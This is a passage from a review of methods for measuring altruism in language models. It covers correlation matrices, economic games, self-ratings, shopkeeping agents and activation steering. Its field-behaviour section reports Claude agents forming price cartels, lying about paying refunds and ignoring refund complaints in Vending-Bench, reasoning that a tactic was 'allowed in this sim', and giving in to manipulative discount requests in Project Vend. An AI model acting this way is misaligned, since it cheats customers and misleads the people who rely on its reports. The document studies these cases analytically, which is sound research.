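| Altruism, tasks | 0.45 | 0.50 | |
| Compliance, tasks | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The two altruism scores correlate at 0.45, well above zero, so the claim passes the first check. A researcher who had measured only altruism would probably report that models have a general altruistic tendency.

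The claim fails the check across methods. The two altruism scores correlate at 0.45 with each other, but altruism in games correlates at 0.50 with compliance in tasks, and altruism in tasks correlates at 0.50 with compliance in games. The claim also fails the check within methods, because altruism and compliance correlate at 0.60 in games and 0.55 in tasks, both higher than 0.45.

The compliance scores pass all three checks, since 0.70 is higher than every correlation between compliance and altruism. So the methods can detect a tendency that extends across games and tasks, in this example compliance.

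The researcher can estimate how much of the 0.45 would remain among models that were equally compliant in games. This is a partial correlation:

*r* = (*r*₁₂ − *r*₁₃*r*₂₃) / √((1 − *r*₁₃²)(1 − *r*₂₃²))

Here *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the two altruism scores, and *r*₁₃ and *r*₂₃ are their correlations with compliance in games. The numbers give

(0.45 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.25)) = 0.15 / √0.48 ≈ 0.22

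If compliance were the only thing connecting the two altruism scores, they would correlate at 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30, which is most of the observed 0.45. Holding one compliance score fixed reduces the variation the altruism scores share (the square of their correlation) from about 20% to about 5%. Holding both compliance scores fixed lowers the correlation a little further, to 0.18.

Even 0.22 may be too high, because controlling for an unreliable compliance score removes only part of compliance's influence. If the compliance score from games had a reliability of 0.8, correcting for the error would lower the partial correlation to about 0.12. But controlling for compliance can also remove too much. A model might comply because it cares about the person who wrote the prompt, and holding compliance fixed would then remove some of the altruism the researcher wants to measure. Researchers can't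 use the arithmetic to distinguish between these cases, which is another reason to measure compliance on trivial matters that affect nobody's welfare.

With 24 models, the 95% interval around 0.22 would run from about −0.21 to 0.58. The difference between 0.45 and 0.50 would also be far too small to detect. The result would therefore neither support nor disprove the claim of a general altruistic value.

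The same correlation of 0.45 could be good evidence in a different matrix. If altruism and compliance correlated at only 0.30 within games, and altruism in tasks correlated at 0.20 with compliance in games, the partial correlation between the two altruism scores, controlling for compliance in games, would be 0.42. Agreement between two altruism scores is therefore hard to interpret until someone has also measured the other traits that could explain it.

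Sometimes the two altruism scores don't agree at all. Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons: both methods may be bad, one may measure something else, or the trait "is not a functional unity", which for altruism would mean that models have separate habits for games and tasks. If scores for other constructs agree well across the same two methods, as they do for compliance here, a general fault in the methods is less likely. The altruism measures could still be poor, so a researcher would have to try better ones before concluding that models have only separate habits.

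### How such matrices have fared with language models

Researchers have begun to build these matrices with language models, but mostly to study the personalities that models simulate or infer from text. The results illustrate the method but don't show what values any model holds.

In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested user simulators, which are language models instructed to act as a particular person. Four models played 75 well-known figures, 40 of them fictional, based on five kinds of description. The researchers measured six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness, in three ways. Each simulated person filled in a questionnaire, chose between courses of action in everyday scenarios, and wrote free answers that another language model scored.

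This produced 360 tests. Measures of the same trait by different methods correlated in 99% of them. That correlation was stronger than the one between different traits across methods in 79% of tests, and stronger than the one between different traits within a method in 71%. All three criteria were met in 68% of tests. Checking only for agreement would have missed the 31% that showed agreement but failed at least one of the two criteria for distinctness. On personas drawn from two collections of ordinary chat logs, 75% and 63% of tests met all three criteria.

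The failures were concentrated in a few traits. Respectfulness and emotional volatility met every criterion in every test. For creative imagination, correlations between different methods of measuring the trait exceeded its correlations with other traits in only 33% of tests when the other traits were measured by a different method, and in only 18% when they were measured by the same method. An average pass rate can hide a trait that the measures barely distinguish from others, and a good result for one value would not justify trusting the scores for another.

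Even the passing results need careful interpretation, because the same model produced all three sets of answers from the same description of the person. Zhang, Tan and colleagues accept that a shared response style could inflate the agreement. A model given a rude character can act rudely in any format, just as a model told to be selfish can keep its money in every game. A matrix of personas can show that the measures distinguish one trait from another, but those traits belong to the roles the model is playing.

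In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from real people's writing. They described each of 5,001 Reddit posts twice, once using word lists and once using a language model to pick out psychological patterns. GPT-4o then used each description to answer questionnaires as if it were the post's author, which produced scores on 26 traits. Across posts, the two scores for the same trait correlated at 0.06 on average, and no trait's correlation exceeded 0.12. Correlations between different traits were similarly low.

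With thousands of posts, a correlation of 0.06 can be statistically significant, but it is far too small to count as agreement. Campbell and Fiske therefore require the correlation to be large enough to be useful as well as significant.

Harry and colleagues take a more favourable view because the two methods agreed well on the shape of each post's profile, with an average correlation of 0.71 across its 26 traits. They conclude that the methods capture the same constructs but calibrate them differently. That explanation is hard to accept, because a correlation doesn't change when one method gives uniformly higher scores or uses a wider scale. A more likely explanation is that most profiles have a similar shape. If GPT-4o rates nearly everyone higher on benevolence than on gambling, the two profiles of a post will look alike even if neither contains much information about its author. Comparing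 profiles of different people's posts would show how much of the 0.71 comes from this.

The same mistake is possible with altruism. Two methods could both show that models generally help more when helping requires little sacrifice, yet rank the models completely differently by how altruistic they are.

### Whether human measures fit models

This method assumes that the constructs and tests make sense for a language model. Lin argues that validating a test on people doesn't validate it for models, because changing who answers changes what the score could mean. A person who agrees with "I worry about the future" may be reporting a feeling that depends on having a body and a future. Nobody has established that a model that consistently agrees with the statement has anything equivalent.

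Part of the evidence comes from factor structures, the patterns in how answers group together. In people, answers about sociability tend to correlate with answers about assertiveness, and psychologists group both under extraversion. Lin cites several analyses in which the human groupings fitted language models' answers poorly. If models' behaviour groups differently, a human-style altruism score could combine unrelated tendencies or split up an important one.

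*AI Psychometrics* (2026), however, reports that responses from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 passed standard checks of both convergent and discriminant validity, while Llama 2 failed the convergent one. The stronger models in each family also did better, so poor fit may partly reflect the limits of older models. But Lin's objection applies even when the fit is good. Lin draws on an account of validity in which a test measures a property only if the property exists and changes in it cause changes in the score, and good correlations alone can't establish either condition.

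The objection is weaker for altruism than for anxiety. An agent doesn't need feelings or a body to give weight to another's gain, even when this sets back its own goal. It can do this by using steps to work on someone else's problem. The objection applies more strongly to the standard tests of altruism, because they rely on money that a model can't spend.

Lin proposes developing "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep a construct's explanatory role without assuming a human-like process behind it. For altruism, this could mean measuring sacrifice in steps or unfinished work, and choosing rivals that are known problems in models, such as telling users what they want to hear. Lin also reports better results from methods that infer a model's values from its free writing, or that add detailed scenarios to the usual abstract questions.

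Contreras tried to fix the problem by building a questionnaire around what language models do. Twenty-five models answered 300 items thirty times each. Their answers yielded five factors, including deference and verbosity, which were stable when Contreras split the data in half. None clearly matched any of the five traits psychologists most often measure in people.

Writing questions about models' own habits removed the borrowed human vocabulary, but the new questionnaire still had poor convergence. Contreras wrote both direct statements and short scenarios for each area of behaviour, and a model's answers depended heavily on the format. Model rankings from the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The questionnaire scores also barely predicted how people rated the models' behaviour.

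## Comparing models across games, self-descriptions and real work

Nobody seems to have built a full matrix of this kind for altruism in language models. The closest studies compare two or three kinds of measure, such as one game with another, or a model's description of itself with its choices. A few accounts also describe models running shops and working alongside other agents, where it is easier to see what a model loses by giving.

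### From simple choices to social dilemmas

Abels and colleagues tested whether the preferences a model shows in simple choices predict how it plays more complicated games. They used three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model took fifteen preference tests of one-off choices between fixed options. They designed five of the tests themselves, and the other ten were established ones, including divisions of tokens like Andreoni and Miller's.

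Each model also played three social dilemmas, which are games where players who look after only themselves can leave the group worse off. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and in every round the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number was a contribution that partly came back to the contributor and partly went to the partner. In the collective-risk dilemma, it was a contribution toward preventing a loss that could hit both players if their combined contributions were too small. In the common-pool resource dilemma, it was the effort a player put into harvesting a shared stock that could run out. The prompt included the partner's rule, so the model didn't have to guess what the partner would do.

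The researchers fitted the same utility function to both kinds of task. The part that covers money is

(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff

where *a* is 0 for a selfish player and 0.5 for one who values both payoffs equally. In terms of the weight *w* on a stranger's dollar, *w* = *a*/(1 − *a*). Other terms cover dislike of inequality and concern for an environmental outcome, which changed with the players' choices but earned them nothing.

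When the prompt gave no instructions about what to value, all three models had an *a* of about 0.5 on the preference tests but close to zero in all three dilemmas. These two values predict opposite behaviour. Suppose each token contributed to the public good gives 0.75 tokens to both the contributor and the partner, which is within the range the researchers used. Ignoring the environment, contributing is then worthwhile for any *a* above 0.25, so a player with *a* = 0.5 contributes everything and one with *a* = 0 contributes nothing.

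Abels and colleagues also used the weights from the preference tests to predict choices in the last round of each dilemma. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of their money and left the partner with little. Poor planning can't explain this, because there are no later rounds to plan for.

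The partners did better in the other two dilemmas, but selfish play could explain that too. A player who prevents a collective loss protects its own tokens as well as the partner's, and harvesting less from a crowded resource can raise a player's own return.

Wording may account for some of the gap between tests and dilemmas, since Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way. Even so, a researcher's conclusion would have depended on the choice of task. Someone who ran only the preference tests would have called all three models altruistic, while someone who ran only the dilemmas would have found consistent self-interest across three games.

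The preference tests also conflict with earlier work about the motive. Cook and colleagues estimated that other open models dislike inequality more than people typically do, whereas Abels and colleagues found almost no dislike of inequality in either kind of task. Both findings could be right, because the models and tests were different. But a preference for equality that appears in one set of allocation tasks and not in another is weak evidence about a model's values in general.

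### What carried over from one dilemma to another

Abels and colleagues also gave each model 24 personas with different priorities. One persona might care only about its own money, and another equally about its partner's money and the environment. Across all the weights, not just altruism, the values they estimated from the models' choices correlated with the intended values at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 on the preference tests. In the dilemmas, personas with an intended altruism weight *a* of 0 and 1 had estimated weights of 0.05 and 0.93.

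Finer differences between personas often disappeared. Personas that should have put a third of their weight on money came out at 0.47, and those that should have put half came out at 0.48. An instruction could also work in one game and fail in another. Personas told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

The researchers then used everything they had fitted in one dilemma, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of an ideal player that pursued the persona's intended priorities and almost never made a mistake. The transferred fit identified the model's choice at least as often as the ideal player did, except when predicting Qwen's play in the common-pool dilemma and when predicting Muse's public goods play from its common-pool play. In every comparison, the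 transferred fit also gave the model's actual choices a higher probability than the ideal player did. Fits from the collective-risk dilemma predicted best, perhaps because it shares features with both of the others.

This transfer is weaker evidence about values than it appears, because the fit included five behavioural parameters as well as the preference weights. The behavioural parameters measure how reliably a model picks its best option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how much it tends to repeat its last choice, and how often it chooses at random. If a model makes random choices at a steady rate, knowing that rate makes it easier to predict in a new game, whatever the model values. The ideal player has no such habits, so it scores very badly whenever a real model makes a mistake. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for most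 of the advantage in assigned probability.

A cleaner test would transfer only the preference weights and re-estimate the behavioural parameters in the new game. The researcher could then swap in a different persona's weights and see whether the predictions get worse. If they don't, the original weights weren't what made the predictions accurate.

Comparing the weights directly gives the best evidence about the weights alone. Across personas, a weight estimated in one dilemma usually correlated with the same weight in another about as strongly as with the instructions, and sometimes more strongly. For altruism, the correlations were strong in Gemma and Qwen. Muse was less consistent, since its altruism in the public goods game correlated more strongly with its instructions than with its altruism in the other two games.

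As in other persona tests, a model could produce this agreement just by following instructions. Developers can use the comparison to check whether an agent will keep representing a user's priorities when the task changes, which is what Abels and colleagues wanted to know. The study's best evidence about what a model values without instructions comes from the condition without personas, where altruism on the preference tests did not carry over to the dilemmas.

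### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared many more models in many more games, with 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, with the full history of play in the prompt.

The models were similar in how well they coordinated with a partner and how many steps of strategic reasoning they seemed to use, but they cooperated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. These rates are averages over ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. One of the ten is about whether to visit a bar that might be crowded, so the average doesn't purely measure generosity.

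Cooperation and trust rose together in some models. GPT-5 Nano was lowest on both, with a trust score of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Anthropic's larger models were near the top on both. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, cooperating only 19.9% of the time but with a trust score of 0.59, higher than the average of any other developer's models. Across the seven developers' averages, the correlation between cooperation and trust is about 0.09, but it is about 0.79 without Llama, the only model from Meta. Whether the study seems to support a general tendency can therefore depend on a single model.

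Cooperation was unrelated to how much models demanded in bargaining, and Affonso concludes that the two are separate dimensions of a model's character. This isn't evidence against a unified altruistic value, though, because an altruist and a selfish player should behave the same way in one of the bargaining games. In that game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. If the other player demands 50, a selfish player should demand 50. An altruist should do the same, because asking for less would leave tokens unclaimed without giving the other player any more.

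It also matters when a model cooperates. The table shows how often four models cooperated after the other player cooperated or defected in the previous round, and how often they cooperated in the last two rounds.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
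| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 nearly always defected in the final round, when the other player could no longer retaliate, so much of their earlier cooperation was probably a way to earn more. Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating at about the same rate as before. Affonso interprets this as a sign that the model treats cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledges that it may not have reasoned backward from the end of the game.

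Even Claude's pattern doesn't fit a fixed weight on the other player's payoff. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, a player who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 points and the other player gains 3. A player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 point and the other player gains 4. Cooperating with a defector does more good for less sacrifice, so a player with a fixed weight who cooperates with cooperators should also cooperate with defectors. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated with defectors. Reciprocity seems a simpler explanation than altruism, though a far-sighted altruist might also punish defection to encourage cooperation later.

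Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite pattern, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection. Affonso found no known strategy that fits this. Llama's low rates look more like noise than linear altruism. A linear altruist with *w* between one quarter and two thirds would cooperate only with defectors, if it expected them to defect again, but it would do so every time.

The overall cooperation rates also depend on whom the models played. The nine most advanced models faced only scripted opponents, while the other sixteen also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for opponents of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If Haiku had responded to Opus's opponents as it responded to its own, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time instead of 37%. That would cut the gap from about 32 percentage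 points to 17. Some scripted opponents copied the model's last move, so Opus's own cooperation led to some of its opponents' cooperation, but the raw gap still overstates how different the models are.

A model's cooperation rate also doesn't reliably predict its successor's. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Even good evidence that one model is altruistic would not show that the next model with a similar name is too.

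Affonso does not report how dictator gifts, trust and public goods contributions correlate across the 25 models. These correlations are the most relevant comparison for judging whether a model has a general tendency to give, and anyone could compute them from the data Affonso has published.

### Self-descriptions and choices

Asking models how altruistic they are would take much less effort than running 38 games. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) compared three measures of altruism across 24 models. In a word test, models sorted 32 words such as "generous" and "greedy" into self-interest or other-interest. In a choice task, they chose between a self-focused and an other-focused option in 17 scenarios, each repeated three times. They also rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism.

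Models averaged 0.87 on the word test, where 0 means no pattern and 1 means that they assigned every kind word to other-interest and every unkind word to self-interest. Since "generous" more or less means other-directed, the high scores mainly show that the models know what the words mean. In the choice task, models picked the other-focused option 65.6% of the time on average, ranging from 47.9% for Mistral Nemo to 85.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% when converted to percentages.

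| Pair of measures | Correlation across 24 models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word test and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word test and self-ratings | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-ratings and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate relationship. The choice score may also be noisy. If all 24 models independently had a 65.6% chance of choosing the altruistic option in each scenario, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11.5 percentage points by chance. The actual figure was 8.8. The effect of chance was probably smaller than 11.5 points, because almost all the models must have given the same answer in some scenarios. Still, with only 17 scenarios, noise could easily obscure a stronger relationship.

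Andric puts more weight on the difference between 77.5% and 65.6%, and describes the models as overestimating their own altruism, but the two percentages measure different things. A self-rating of 6 out of 7 for encouraging small favours is not a prediction of how the model will answer in 17 scenarios, several of which involve large sacrifices. The correlations are a better test because they measure only whether models that rate themselves higher also choose the altruistic option more often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in which Zhang and colleagues found their direction for giving, gave itself the lowest rating, 45.2%, but chose the other-focused option 62.5% of the time, which is close to average.

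The choices were also an unusual measure of altruism because Andric's prompts presented them as advice to a friend, who would be the one making any sacrifice. In one scenario, the friend could wait for help or swim out to a drowning stranger, and a sensible adviser might recommend waiting. Andric used forced choices because, in a pilot study that offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time, which hid any differences between them. The pilot result may be the most informative one for economic games, where an even split is nearly always available.

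Contreras used better evidence of behaviour. Each of 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers for the five tendencies the models had described in themselves. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings averaged 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The human ratings were reliable enough to reveal a relationship, because they correlated at 0.51 with ratings by three language models acting as judges.

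People rated caution more reliably than the other tendencies, yet the models' own descriptions of their caution correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Wordiness was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. Altruism was not among the five tendencies, so models may describe it more accurately than they describe their caution. Given these results and Andric's, researchers who use self-ratings to measure altruism should first show that those ratings predict choices.

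Contreras also found a problem with using language models as judges. On a broad scale of helpfulness and engagement, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same models. The rated models and the judges may share a standard of good behaviour that differs from people's. A study that scored altruism with a language model and checked the scores against self-descriptions could find good agreement for this reason alone.

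Results for the same model can also conflict between studies. GPT-5 Mini chose the altruistic option in 72.9% of Andric's trials but cooperated in only 6.3% of Affonso's. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the altruistic option less often than GPT-5 Mini in Andric's study (64.6%) but cooperated far more often in Affonso's (70.4%). Giving generous advice to a friend and cooperating with an opponent may be largely unrelated.

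### Field behaviour in models

A language model's field behaviour is what it does in real or realistic work when nothing marks the situation as a test and helping a third party uses up resources, such as money the model is responsible for or steps it needs for its own job. The third party can't be the user, because helping the user is already the model's job.

Removing the signs of a test can change what a model does. Cook and colleagues found that most of their models split money about evenly in a dictator game but moved toward self-interest when the prompt presented the decision as something else, such as a currency exchange. If the new wording hides that another person gains or loses, an altruist would keep more too. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that a model that shares in a game will also share at work.

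Anthropic's *Project Vend* is one of the best-documented cases of a model handling real money. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They told it in the prompt to make profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Every discount worked against its assigned goal. The customers were real people, although many were Anthropic staff trying to make it misbehave.

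The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the agent into numerous discount codes and it gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Other losses were plainly errors, as when it sold metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without looking them up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. That sale would have pleased the customer and made a profit, so neither generosity nor greed explains why the agent didn't make it.

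Compliance explains the discounts better than generosity does. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. The agent also didn't always look after its customers. It kept charging $3 for a Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free from the fridge next to the shop.

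Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025) describes the second phase, in which newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Another AI agent acted as their manager. After the manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

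The agent could see what it had paid, so ignorance of costs is a weaker explanation here. Something kept making both agents lenient, though in different ways. Anthropic again attributes this to training the models to be helpful, and compares the agents to "a friend who just wants to be nice".

That comparison doesn't rule out real generosity, but the agents also gave in to requests that had little to do with kindness. Staff persuaded the shopkeeper to end all its messages with a particular emoji. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for future onion deliveries until someone told them that US law bans such contracts. If an agent agrees to almost anything, its discounts are poor evidence that it cares about customers. The shopkeeper also made one employee an ungenerous offer of a security job at $10 an hour, though it may not have known that this was below California's legal minimum wage.

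Newer Claude models have behaved much less kindly in Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of running a vending machine business for a year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than its rivals, partly by avoiding refunds and coordinating prices. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a later model that set an earnings record while ignoring complaints that warranted refunds.

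Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most cooperative model in Affonso's study, which may be less of a contradiction than it seems. Keeping prices high is the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma between two sellers who could each earn more by undercutting the other. Customers pay the higher prices but are not players in the game, so a model can score high on cooperation while showing very little regard for anyone outside the deal.

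These simulations can't settle whether a model would act the same way in a real shop, because it may know that nobody is losing real money. In one transcript, Opus 4.8 reasoned that messages about prices were "allowed in this sim".

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that agents working alongside one another on separate tasks often did each other favours, although nobody had told them to and they shared no reward. Such favours are evidence of altruism only if they set back the helper's own work. They could also be compliance, since a peer's request for help looks much like a user's.

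Ordinary conversations with users provide weaker evidence of field behaviour. A model may praise generosity or recommend a charity in thousands of chats without giving anything up, so its replies are closer to Andric's advice task than to a sacrifice.

### A study that would connect games and work

No published study seems to correlate how much models give in economic games with their behaviour in the field. The cases above involve different models, and most lack a matching measure of giving, so they don't show whether the models that share most in a dictator game also help most at work.

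A study could test this by giving the same models both kinds of task. The games would be dictator decisions at several prices, with some versions disguised as an unfamiliar story. The work would be a range of ordinary jobs that turn out better the more steps the model uses, such as searching for a cheap supplier or tidying a customer database. During each job, the model would come across someone else's problem that it could fix, such as an error in another team's records. The user's instructions would let the model decide how to use its steps, so helping would break no rule, but it would leave fewer steps for the job and make the user's result somewhat worse.

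Half of these problems should come with a request for help and half without one, because an agent that helps only when asked may only be compliant. Some jobs should contain an error that affects nobody. An agent that fixes those errors just as often probably cares about keeping records accurate. The researchers would subtract the rate of fixing harmless errors from the rate of helping to get a score for altruism. They should also read the agents' reasoning and set aside any run in which the model mentions a test, although a model can suspect one without writing it down.

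The number of models needed depends on how many jobs each one does. In people, the average correlation between games and a single kind of field behaviour is about 0.14. Detecting a correlation that small with 80% power would take about 400 models. If single decisions by models correlate that weakly, averaging ten games and ten jobs would raise the correlation to about 0.62, and about 18 independent models would be enough. Near-copies from the same developer would not be independent, so a realistic study would need several times that number, from as many developers as possible.

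Before comparing jobs with games, the researchers should check that models which help more in one job also help more in the others. If they don't, the work score might not be measuring anything, and a low correlation between it and the game score would mean little.

The same data would allow a stricter test within each model. A researcher could use a model's dictator game decisions to estimate the price at which it stops giving, then predict how many of its own steps it will give up to save someone else ten. If the prediction held for jobs the researcher had not used to set the exchange rate between dollars and steps, that would be much better evidence of a single value than a high average in both the games and the jobs.

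## Finding a direction that changes giving in several games

When a model's weights are public, researchers can steer it toward generosity and observe its choices in games that weren't used to find the steering direction. This is a more direct test than correlations between models' scores, which can't establish what happens inside any one model.

### From pairs of prompts to a direction

Most of these studies follow the same steps.

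1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "generous" versus "selfish", and record the model's activations for each prompt at a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the activations for the second prompt in each pair from those for the first.
3. Average the differences over all the pairs.
4. Steer the model along the average while it answers a neutral prompt, and see whether its choice changes.

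With *n* pairs, steps 2 and 3 give the direction

**v** = (1/*n*) × Σ [**h**(first prompt) − **h**(second prompt)]

where **h** stands for the activations.

Averaging helps because any two prompts differ in more ways than the researcher intended. "Generous" and "selfish" also differ in tone and in the phrases they usually appear in. Over many pairs with different wordings, these unintended differences tend to cancel out, but any difference that all the pairs share remains. If the first prompt in every pair describes a nicer person, the direction may represent niceness in general, however many pairs the researcher adds.

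### Splitting activations into features

Zhang and colleagues added a stage between subtracting and steering. Activations are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers to store them in, so each number plays a part in many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time:

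**h** ≈ **b** + Σ *aᵢ***d***ᵢ*

Here **d***ᵢ* is the fixed direction of feature *i*, *aᵢ* is how active that feature is on the current text, and **b** is a constant. Nearly all the *aᵢ* are zero for any given text, so a feature often corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as the number zero or sadness.

The autoencoders in this study had 64 features for every number in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, or about 8.4 million across the 32 layers. To find the relevant ones, the researchers took the difference **δ** between the activations for the "generous" and "selfish" dictator prompts, and measured how far it pointed along each feature:

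*Aᵢ* = **δ** · **d***ᵢ*

They repeated this with eight variants of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, the adjectives or the phrasing. They kept a feature only if it was active in at least one prompt of every pair and *Aᵢ* had the same sign every time. Of these, they took the 2,048 with the largest average effect, about 0.024% of all features. The selected features were most common in the middle of the network, around layer 20.

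The researchers then ran the model on six standard benchmarks. Three require quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, and three require several steps of reasoning, such as school arithmetic. Of the 2,048 features, 983 were active often enough to classify. The researchers divided these into thirds, labelling the 327 most associated with quick judgements "System 1" features and the 328 most associated with reasoning "System 2" features, after psychologists' names for intuitive and deliberate thinking. The labels describe which benchmarks activate a feature, and don't imply that the model has two ways of thinking.

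### Swapping activations between prompts

A feature can be more active under the generous prompt without affecting the answer. Activation patching tests whether features affect it. The researcher runs the model on the generous prompt and changes only certain features, setting their activity to the values they had under the selfish prompt. If those features affect the answer, the gift should fall toward its level under the selfish prompt.

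Without patching, Llama gave 49.1% on average under the generous prompt and 22.1% under the selfish one. The table shows how much patching changed the 49.1% average.

| Features replaced | Movement in the average gift (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 18.6 |
| The 655 classified as System 1 or System 2 | 18.8 |
| The 328 System 2 features | 10.3 |
| The 327 System 1 features | 1.0 |
| 327 of the remaining features, chosen at random | 0.5 |

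Patching all 2,048 features closed about 69% of the gap between the two prompts, so some of the word's influence doesn't pass through these features. Patching only the 655 classified features had as much effect as patching the full set. Separately, the System 1 and System 2 groups changed the gift by 10.3 and 1.0 points, much less in total than the 18.8 points they changed it together. Zhang and colleagues conclude that System 2 features act more directly on the answer, but the System 1 features are probably more important than the table suggests.

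The researchers also checked which output words each feature makes more likely. Some features promote words about dividing the money, such as "split", "50" and "zero", and others promote emotional words, such as "sadness" and "excitement". Patching the first kind changed the gift substantially, while patching the emotional ones did almost nothing. This result fits a rule for dividing money at least as well as it fits concern for the other player, but it is only a hint because the classification is crude. A feature counts as being about fairness if any one of its ten most promoted words is on a list that includes "even", "part" and "middle".

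### Taking the direction to other games

Zhang and colleagues built a steering direction by combining the changes in the 655 features between the two prompts. They added it, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activations while the model answered a neutral dictator prompt. Positive values of α concentrated the answers around an even split, and negative values moved them toward zero. Larger values had larger effects.

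They then applied the same direction in games they had not used to build it. With α = 1, the model generally offered more in the ultimatum game, contributed more in the public goods game and gave more in dictator games where each dollar was worth $4 or 25 cents to the recipient. With α = −1, it became less generous. In the trust game, the average investment rose from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering.

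All these prompts ask for a whole number *x*, and in all but one a larger *x* means more money for the other player. The exception asks for the ultimatum responder's smallest acceptable offer, where a larger *x* means the responder demands more. A direction that only made the model name larger numbers could therefore produce the higher offers, contributions and investments.

To test this, the researchers steered the model while it answered three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 8 days, and the question is when it covers half the lake. The correct answer is 7 days, but many people say 4. Steering barely changed the model's answers to any of the three.

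This is good evidence against a general push toward larger numbers, and the lily pad puzzle is also some evidence against a general habit of halving. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a push that would change a more open choice may not change an answer the model is confident of. Asking the model to divide $100 between two accounts of its own would be a harder test, because no split is wrong.

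Two tasks in the study's appendix come close to that. In one, the model divides $100 between a safe asset and a risky one that is equally likely to double the money or lose it. In the other, it divides $100 between cash today and an investment that returns 10% more after a year. Zhang and colleagues steered the model with the dictator direction in both tasks, and describe the results as consistent with evidence that preferences in different economic domains can be correlated. Nobody else gains or loses in either task, so any effect of steering would have to come from something other than regard for another player.

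### A direction built from moral dilemmas

All the games in that study, including the one used to find the direction, were about money. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) started from text less closely related to the games being tested. They adapted the persona-vector method that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) used in *Persona vectors* to detect and change traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up.

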